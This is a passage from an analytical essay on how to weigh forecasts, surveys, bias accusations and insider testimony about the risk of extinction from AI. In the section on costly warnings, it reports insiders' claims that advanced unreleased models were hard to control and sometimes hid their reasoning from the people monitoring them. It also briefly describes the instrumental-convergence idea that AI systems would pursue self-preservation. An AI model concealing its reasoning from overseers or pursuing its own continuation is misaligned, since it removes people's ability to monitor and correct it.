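Narayanan and Kapoor also say that if we give these estimates any weight, we should prefer the superforecasters', because trained forecasters have outperformed domain experts in past research. This argument relies on a track record, although their essay argues that track records are no guide here. Later results also weaken it, because the experts did better than the superforecasters on the AI questions that have since resolved.

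### From bee stings to extinction

They have a better argument, which doesn't depend on scoring. If someone who is excellent at predicting elections announced that aliens would land within a year, we would not believe it, because skill at predicting elections doesn't suggest skill at predicting aliens. They think extinction from AI is just as unlike anything forecasters have practiced on. Luke Muehlhauser, in a review cited by *Is it so much to ask for a nice reliable aggregated x-risk*, found no good data on whether people who forecast well over short periods can do so over long ones.

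Karger thinks researchers can narrow this gap by asking people about rare events whose rates are already known, since the answers can be checked immediately. He tried this on Luisa Rodriguez during the interview. She first put an American's chance of dying from a bee or wasp sting below one in a million. After he told her that the figure for lightning is about one in 300,000, she changed her answer to one in 70,000. The true figure is around one in 50,000. Such a test would quickly reveal G's habit of never going below 1%.

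The next step would be to ask gradually less familiar questions, such as how many people will die from lightning in fifty years, when the old rate is only a rough guide. If the same people stayed accurate as the old rates became less useful, we would have some reason to trust them slightly beyond the questions anyone could check. Giving people comparisons to help them estimate can also skew their answers. When FRI showed members of the public a list of rare events and their odds, several picked the lowest probability on the list for extinction from AI. When FRI removed the lowest items, they picked the new lowest, so they may have meant only "very unlikely".

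Some parts of an extinction estimate are closer to ordinary forecasting than others. An estimate of the risk from AI combines the probability that very capable systems will exist by some date with the probability that they would then cause a catastrophe. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that a good record on AI milestones is evidence about future milestones, so a record can help with the first part. But the 22 people in FRI's second study already largely agreed on that part. The skeptics gave a 90% chance that AI would outperform humans in nearly all economically relevant fields by 2100, and the concerned group gave 88%. The two groups were also fairly close on the chance of very bad outcomes from AI over the next thousand years, at 30% and 40%. They disagreed mainly about how soon things would go wrong, and few people have a record on questions like that.

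If skill does carry over, it may not favor low estimates. In the discussion of FRI's announcement, one commenter noted that some of the strongest performers in another forecasting competition, including the group Samotsvety and the combined forecasts on the website Metaculus, gave higher estimates of AI risk than the average superforecaster. The commenter admitted that these were a handful of cases noticed by someone worried about AI. This is weak evidence, but it makes it harder to assume that better forecasters must give lower estimates.

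### Eliezer Yudkowsky's past predictions

Readers want to know about one person's record more often than a group's. In 2022 Ben Garfinkel, who works on AI governance, reviewed Eliezer Yudkowsky's past predictions. Yudkowsky had just published an essay that treated humanity's death from AI as virtually certain. Garfinkel noticed that the essay strongly affected many people even though it contained few new arguments. He concluded that they were deferring to Yudkowsky, so Yudkowsky's reliability mattered.

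Garfinkel argued that Yudkowsky had made dramatic and overconfident predictions about technology at each stage of his career. As a young man, for instance, Yudkowsky thought that nanotechnology, the engineering of machines at the scale of molecules, would probably kill everyone within about a decade. Garfinkel accepted that Yudkowsky had thought about AI risk for longer than almost anyone and had developed many of the original arguments. But he thought Yudkowsky's record of predictions at least canceled out these advantages, so readers should give his estimates no more weight than those of other established researchers.

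Critics objected to how Garfinkel had chosen his examples, which he himself had called "cherry-picked". The objection is serious. Suppose someone has made 100 predictions. A critic who looks for three bad ones will find them whether 10 or 60 of the 100 were bad, so finding them has a likelihood ratio of 1. Three predictions drawn at random would be over 200 times as likely to all be bad if 60 of the 100 were bad as if 10 were. Garfinkel later conceded that he should have explained his method. He had meant to pick the main prediction behind Yudkowsky's work at each stage, took the examples that came to mind, and then doubted that he could show they were the main ones.

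Garfinkel still gave the nanotechnology example some weight. One critic had compared it to digging up a silly high school essay, which anyone might have written. He replied that very few people in their early twenties conclude that a new technology will soon kill everyone and then build their careers around the danger. The prediction also closely resembles what Yudkowsky now predicts about AI, so it is more relevant than a random youthful mistake. That seems right, though a single prediction from so long ago can't justify discounting his current views by much.

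Another objection was that people should weigh Yudkowsky's arguments instead of his record. An AI safety researcher told readers to skip Garfinkel's review and read an essay by Paul Christiano, who works on alignment, listing where he agreed and disagreed with Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky's own principle that argument screens off authority supports this advice for readers who can follow the dispute. Garfinkel answered that most people, especially newcomers, have to rely on both the arguments and the record. Christiano's list helps readers see which steps are in dispute, but those who can't judge the steps themselves still have to decide whose judgment to rely on.

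The same researcher also thought that Garfinkel was measuring the wrong thing. Original thinkers will make mistakes, and many people with clean records have never risked a bold claim. On this view, we should rely on original thinkers mainly to tell us which ideas to take seriously, and the accuracy of their probabilities matters much less. Garfinkel agreed that Yudkowsky was unusually original, but compared him to the first person to take seriously the theory that COVID-19 leaked from a laboratory. That person deserves credit for raising the possibility early, but may not be the best judge of whether it is true.

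For some decisions the probability matters a lot. Another researcher pointed out that if AI is 99.99% certain to kill everyone, work to prevent extinction by an engineered pandemic makes a lasting difference in only one case out of 10,000, compared with more than half of cases if the probability is below 50%. Nobody in the discussion proposed taking such an extreme number literally, and the critic of Garfinkel's review suggested allowing for Yudkowsky's overconfidence and then giving his general outlook considerable weight. But a reader who does this has to decide how much overconfidence to allow for, and Yudkowsky's past predictions are one of the few sources of evidence on that.

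## AI risk warnings: accusations of bias on every side

Few of the people who warn about AI, or who dismiss the danger, have made enough checkable predictions for anyone to judge them by their record, so their opponents usually question their motives instead. Critics say that those who warn want funding, status or rules that burden their competitors, and that those who dismiss the danger are protecting their profits or careers.

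After the 2022 tournament, in which AI experts gave higher estimates of extinction risk than superforecasters did, members of an online forum argued about whether safety researchers have an incentive to exaggerate. One was baffled by talk of "giant financial and status incentives", since anyone who wanted to be rich and famous could find many better careers than AI safety. Another answered that a safety researcher's job and standing depend entirely on the risk being high. Both could be right, because the modest rewards make it unlikely that greed drew people into the field, but someone who has spent ten years there would lose a lot by deciding that the danger was small. A third thought the loss would mostly be of status, because people with these skills can easily find other work.

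Someone else objected that the explanation is too easy to adjust. AI developers profit from playing down the danger, so we could just as easily attribute low estimates to self-interest, and we could explain the views of experts on nuclear war or climate change the same way. Selection can also work in both directions. People who think the risk is tiny seldom become safety researchers, but forecasters who think it is large may have left forecasting to work on safety, leaving behind those who are less worried. As with stories about evolution, we learn almost nothing from a motive that we could find whichever answer someone gave.

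### The AI Impacts survey

In early 2024, newspapers reported that AI researchers saw a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity. The figure came from AI Impacts' survey of 2,778 researchers. According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, some researchers suspected that AI Impacts' funders had influenced the questions. The organization had received money from Open Philanthropy and Effective Altruism Funds, which promote the effective altruism movement.

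Katja Grace, who co-led the survey, said this criticism was "probably hard to head off" without denouncing the movement. She pointed out that she had written one of the best essays on the arguments against expecting AI to cause extinction, and that her colleagues held more varied views than people assume. Her essay is relevant because someone who only wanted to raise the alarm is unlikely to have written it, but it matters less than the questionnaire, which anyone can read.

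Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined to take part. He objected that some of them required researchers to assume that machines will eventually outperform humans at every task. His complaint about those questions is fair, but the question behind the 5% figure doesn't require that assumption. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) quotes its wording, which asks for the chance that "future AI advances" will cause extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. A more serious problem, whoever paid for the survey, is that people's answers to such questions can depend enormously on the format, as titotal's comparison of percentages and odds showed.

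Another weakness is the low response rate. AI Impacts invited about 20,000 researchers, and about 14% took part. If half of the respondents put the risk at 5% or more, the share among everyone invited could be anywhere from 7% to 93%. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, ignored her invitation because she doesn't usually respond when strangers ask her to do more work. She suspected that junior researchers were more likely to answer because they get less email, but nobody knows whether that would raise or lower the result.

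The funding was a good reason to check the survey for slanted questions. Once a reader has done that, the funding mainly helps explain why AI Impacts chose this topic. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher who took part and later regretted it, thought that vague speculation about extinction distracts from more urgent harms. He may be right, but a survey can still measure opinion accurately on a topic its funders care about.

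### David Sacks and Anthropic

In October 2025 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, published an essay saying he was "deeply afraid" of where AI was heading. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was advising the White House on AI, replied that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Pietsch (2025) reported in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* that Sacks also blamed the company for a "state regulatory frenzy" that he said was damaging startups. Regulatory capture occurs when a company shapes the rules of its industry to its own advantage. On this theory, frightening talk leads to laws that only large companies can afford to obey.

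Clark called the attack "perplexing", according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. Nextgov's *Anthropic CEO defends support for AI regulations, alignment with Trump policies* (2025) reported that Dario Amodei responded to the attack with a public statement, in which he mostly defended the company's policies. Anthropic had supported SB 53, a California law that makes the largest AI developers publish their safety procedures. But the law exempts companies with yearly revenue below $500 million, and Anthropic had proposed an early version of that exemption. Amodei added that harming startups would make no sense because they are among Anthropic's most important customers.

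The exemption is good evidence against the charge about startups, and anyone can check it in the text of the law. It does not rule out the milder charge that the law favors Anthropic over its large competitors. Anthropic has published a safety policy since 2023, so a law requiring one requires little new work from it.

Sacks also had interests at stake, as an investor in technology and as an official whose job was to help American AI grow. A reader who discounts Clark because his company might gain from regulation should also discount Sacks because investors might lose from it. It is also unclear whether Clark's warning served his company's interests. In *Anthropic’s AI Principles Make It a White House Target*, Lee (2025) argued that the company's stance had made it a target. If so, the warning also did the company some harm.

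### Four ways to conclude that an opponent is biased

In *Debunking Biased Thinkers (Including Ourselves)*, Ballantyne (2015) asks when we may reject what someone tells us because we think they are biased. He calls a person biased if they tend to form inaccurate or unreasonable views on some question, though any particular view may still be right. He describes four strategies for concluding that an opponent is biased.

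The crudest accusation of bias is dogmatic dismissal. A skeptic reasons that the risk from AI is tiny, so Evan Hubinger must be wrong. Since Hubinger is intelligent, knows the evidence and hasn't just made a slip, the skeptic concludes that he must be biased. Anyone can use this reasoning against anyone who disagrees with them, including people who know far more, and Hubinger can use it against the skeptic. The reasoning also violates the independence requirement.

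A better strategy relies on evidence so strong that only a biased person could resist it. The philosopher Peter van Inwagen gives the example of the Flat Earth Society, which has some very clever members who know about the photographs of Earth from space. Ballantyne accepts this reasoning but thinks it seldom applies to the disagreements we care about. It doesn't seem to apply to AI risk, where neither side has evidence as decisive as those photographs.

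The third strategy is to point to a biasing factor. Ballantyne takes his example from Christensen. At a contest for high-school musicians, you are convinced that Kirsten played much better than Aksel. The man next to you thinks the opposite, and then you find out that he is Aksel's father. You can now give his opinion less weight because parents can't be expected to judge their own children impartially. You knew that before either child played, so your reason doesn't depend on your view that Kirsten played better.

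This inference requires that the factor tends to distort such judgments, that it applies to this person and that nothing we know of counteracts it. If Aksel's father is a professional contest judge with special training in avoiding favoritism, being Aksel's father is no longer enough to show that he is biased. Ballantyne adds that we must have searched properly for counteracting facts, since we could otherwise be unaware of them simply because we hadn't looked. A critic who mentions AI Impacts' funding but ignores Grace's essay has not done this search properly.

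Finally, a person accused of bias can argue that he isn't biased. The philosopher Richard Fumerton wrote that he has more self-knowledge than many academics, and therefore a more neutral perspective on many philosophical and political issues. If one side of a dispute must be biased and his side isn't, the other side must be. Fumerton admitted that saying this risks "sounding like a bit of a jerk".

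### The bias blind spot

Psychologists have found that people generally see bias much more readily in others than in themselves, a tendency known as the bias blind spot. One cause is that people judge others by their behavior but judge themselves by introspection, which does not reveal most biases.

Lack of oxygen has a similar effect, as Aisha's case suggested. In an early experiment on altitude, two scientists sat in a steel chamber while a pump removed the air. Onlookers saw that the two were blue and could hardly stand, so they raised the pressure again. One of the scientists wrote indignantly in the notes, "some bastard has turned tap".

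People also tend to assume that they see the world as it is, so a well-informed person who disagrees with them looks biased. In one study, American and Canadian students who opposed the US president's decision to invade Iraq thought he was more biased by self-interest than supporters did. A third cause is that people like to think well of themselves. In a survey of college teachers, 94% rated their own work above average.

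The blind spot badly damages Fumerton's strategy, because biased people also feel unbiased, so the feeling is no evidence that he is. He needs a check that does not rely on introspection, and few exist. Psychologists recommend arguing against one's own first judgment, but people who try hard to do this often end up more convinced that they were right.

Pointing to a biasing factor is more promising, but our ideas about what biases people may be wrong. Experiments show that people sometimes expect others to be more biased than they really are. We also tend to explain other people's behavior by their character when their situation explains it better. For example, we think a cyclist who crashes is reckless, when he may just have been late for an appointment. The same factor may also apply to us, in which case the strategy will, in Ballantyne's words, "explode in our hands" and discredit both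 sides.

Ballantyne concludes that we should be less confident in many controversial views, because we can't dismiss as many opponents as we would like. This is reasonable advice for someone who has no data on anyone's bias. But the blind spot is largely a failure to notice our own bias, and we can correct for that by suspecting ourselves more, without suspecting others any less. Ballantyne also allows that some cases are easy, such as Aksel's father or climate scientists paid by the oil industry. A doctor who discounts a company's drug trial is in an even stronger position, since she can rely on data instead of her own feeling that she is neutral.

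### If everyone gets the same discount

Suppose Aksel's father is sitting next to Kirsten's mother at a contest in which both children are competing. She is right to suspect him of bias, but he can say the same about her. Nearly everyone in the AI debate has a similar personal stake, so it is tempting to discount everybody equally.

Let H again be the claim that an ideal assessor would put the risk of catastrophe above 10%. Suppose a reader hears three people warn that the risk is high and one say that it is low, and that all four reached their views independently. Before any discount for bias, each warning multiplies the reader's odds on H by 3, and the reassurance divides them by 3. If the reader discounts all four equally, the factor falls to 1.5 for the warnings and the reassurance alike.

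| How the reader treats the four reports | Combined likelihood ratio | Final credence in H, starting from 10% | Final credence in H, starting from 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| At full value | 9 | 50% | 93% |
| With an equal discount | 2.25 | 20% | 77% |
| Ignores them all | 1 | 10% | 60% |

Discounting all testimony equally for bias weakens the side with more witnesses the most, and here that is the side warning about AI risk. It also moves readers back toward their original views, which may not be moderate. Two people who reject all testimony as biased will keep disagreeing exactly as before, and they may have got their original views from the people they now ignore.

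Discounting everyone's estimates equally is fair only if their biases are about equally strong. An executive whose wealth is mostly in AI shares has more at stake than a professor who would be slightly embarrassed to be wrong. A reader who can't tell how biased each of them is may reasonably apply the same discount to both, but is then guessing that their biases are about equal.

### Ignorance or selection

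People's backgrounds are often easier to establish than their motives, but they can be just as hard to interpret. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts about their beliefs and their knowledge of safety research. One question was about instrumental convergence, the theory that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same subgoals, such as self-preservation. The experts least familiar with such ideas were the least worried. Among those who knew about scalable oversight (ways of supervising AI systems more capable than people), 15% agreed that we can always just turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41% of the others.

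Field suggests that some skepticism comes from not knowing the research. A skeptic can reply that people read this research because they are already worried. Most people who think astrology is nonsense couldn't define a trine (an angle between two planets that astrologers consider lucky), and learning the term wouldn't change their minds.

The link between familiarity and worry was also weak. Familiarity with instrumental convergence had a correlation of −0.23 with the belief that catastrophic risks are overstated, so it accounts for only about 5% of the variation in that belief. About one in ten of the people Field emailed replied, and most of the safety researchers among them came from the fellowship that funded the study. Of the experts, 21% knew instrumental convergence well or fairly well and at least 37% knew a little about it, although the abstract states that only 21% "had heard of"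 it.

Field's survey also included a small test of the two explanations. Each participant read one of four randomly assigned passages, three of which warned about advanced technology. If the skeptics were calm because they were uninformed, the warnings should have made them more worried. Concern rose slightly, but not by enough to rule out chance. This is weak evidence against the ignorance explanation, because a short passage teaches little and only 87 people reached this part of the survey.

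In March 2026, Kestin and Soares surveyed people before and after an hour-long event at Harvard, where Soares argued that AI could cause extinction and Kestin raised objections. Of the 15 people who knew a little about the subject beforehand, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten self-described experts, none raised their estimates and two lowered them.

Before the event, the newcomers and the experts had given similar estimates, which seems to conflict with Field's result. But people who know little about AI risk are unlikely to attend a talk on extinction unless they are worried about it, so the newcomers who came were probably more worried than most. Their shift afterwards could mean that ignorance had kept their estimates too low, or that a persuasive speaker can easily move people who haven't heard many of the counterarguments. We can't learn much from the experts'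 shift because it is so small, though Soares had no motive to invent it, since it goes against his own view.

Familiarity with AI products, by contrast, seems to be associated with less fear of AI. Anthropic (2026) surveyed nearly 52,000 Americans for its Public Record and found that 54% of those who use AI at work every day fear it will cause job losses, compared with 70% of those who don't use it. Using AI may reassure people, or people who fear it may avoid it.

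### Anthropic's staff and the public

In August 2026 Anthropic asked 1,334 of its staff and 10,980 US adults what they expected from AI. In *The AI expectations gap* (2026), Sacher, Cotter and colleagues report that 91% of staff but only 39% of US adults expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. But the two groups had similar views of what AI could already do, according to *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), a Korean summary of the study. People who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and this link was about equally strong in both groups.

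One explanation for the gap is that the staff know more. They work with models the public hasn't seen, and they get more out of AI. On tasks that suit AI, 59% of them said it cut the time to a quarter or less, compared with 26% of US adults who use AI at work. Another explanation is that people who expect rapid progress are more likely to apply to an AI company, and owning shares in one gives them a reason to keep expecting it.

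Their agreement about the present seems to favor the staff, because enthusiasts might be expected to exaggerate what AI can do today too. But it is quite possible for a bias to appear only in long-range forecasts, as the 2022 tournament suggested, since a forecast for 2030 can't yet be checked the way today's AI can be tested.

Later events have supported the staff. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reports that an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been unsolved for more than 150 years. Few people would rank this below Nobel-winning work. The staff were therefore probably better judges than the public of how fast AI would improve, but this does not show that they are better judges of how dangerous it will be.

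### Warnings that cost something

A speaker's motives can also make testimony more credible. American courts accept some secondhand statements because the original speaker would be unlikely to make such a damaging admission if it were false. Similarly, a warning about AI can deserve extra weight if the speaker loses money, friends or a career by giving it.

The sacrifice involved in warning raises the likelihood ratio only if it deters false warnings proportionally more than true ones. The neutral estimator in the earlier example warned with probability 0.6 if H was true and 0.1 if it was false. If the sacrifice halves both probabilities, the ratio is still 6. But people who are only half convinced may be the first to keep quiet. If the probabilities fall to 0.3 and 0.03, the ratio rises to 10, and a warning raises a reader's credence in H from 10% to 53% instead of 40%.

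The same deterrent makes silence less informative. If the estimator doesn't warn, the reader's credence falls to 7.4% instead of 4.7%. The lack of public dissent among particle physicists was weak evidence for the same reason.

In November 2026, Mills reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies' strongest unreleased models could be safely released. More than two dozen sources described the internal debates. They said the models had been difficult, if not impossible, to control in internal tests, and the most advanced ones sometimes hid their reasoning from the people monitoring them. Some insiders wanted the companies to stop training new models entirely.

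This looks like testimony against interest, because delays cost the companies sales and many employees presumably own shares. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) describes Anthropic as a public company worth $1 trillion. But the sources did not give their names, so they risked less than Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic before warning about extinction. Some of the sources did not work at either company, and readers can't tell which ones owned shares.

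Selection is a bigger problem, because at companies of this size a reporter could probably find two dozen worried people whether worry was common or rare. Two dozen is less than 2% of the Anthropic staff who answered the August survey. The sources' claim that many of their colleagues agree with them would be much stronger evidence if an anonymous poll of all employees confirmed it.

An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that the company "may slow down or hold back even when it costs us". A company gives up almost nothing by saying this. The spokesperson also said that Anthropic had delayed training a recent model to improve security, which is better evidence that it takes the danger seriously, though outsiders don't know how much it gave up by delaying.

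### Costs that hide benefits

Seymour could reply that such warnings are not against the companies' interest, because investors may want to own part of a company whose employees describe its model as too powerful to release. The share sale that Hubinger's warning was supposed to complicate went ahead in autumn 2026 anyway. This doesn't show that the warning helped, or that making it took no courage. The likelihood ratio depends on the loss Hubinger expected when he spoke, not on how things turned out.

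Amodei's 2025 statement is similarly ambiguous. He wrote that Anthropic was giving up significant revenue by restricting sales to companies under Chinese control. He also mentioned a two-year, $200 million agreement with the US Department of War. A company that wants such customers may gain from being strict with China, so the restriction may have cost Anthropic less than it seems.

Biologists provided a clearer example in December 2024. Many molecules in living things could exist in two forms, like left and right hands, and all known life uses the same form of each. A mirror bacterium would be built from the opposite forms. Immune systems recognize germs partly by the shapes of their molecules, so such a bacterium might infect people, animals and plants without triggering their normal defenses. Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota and 37 other scientists warned in the journal Science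 that nobody should create one unless research showed it would be safe. Adamala had been working toward a mirror cell, but stopped after studying the risks.

A biologist in her position who thought the danger was remote would probably have carried on, so her warning deserves more weight than the same warning from a biosecurity campaigner. We also can't explain it by saying that worried people choose to enter the field, because she became worried after she had started. But this applies only to some of the 38, since others had never planned to make a mirror cell and gave up nothing by opposing it.

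Even Adamala may have lost less than it appears. The scientists thought mirror bacteria were at least a decade away, so she gave up a distant and uncertain success, and the scientists received worldwide attention in return. They also did not ask for limits on research into mirror-image molecules, which may be useful as drugs.

A cynic can find a hidden benefit like this behind almost any sacrifice. To test his explanation, we can ask whether he would also have blamed Adamala's career if she had continued her work and declared it safe. If so, his suspicion does not depend on anything she did. The group also published a technical report of about 300 pages on how mirror bacteria might spread and cause disease. Immunologists and ecologists can check its reasoning without working out what Adamala gained or lost.
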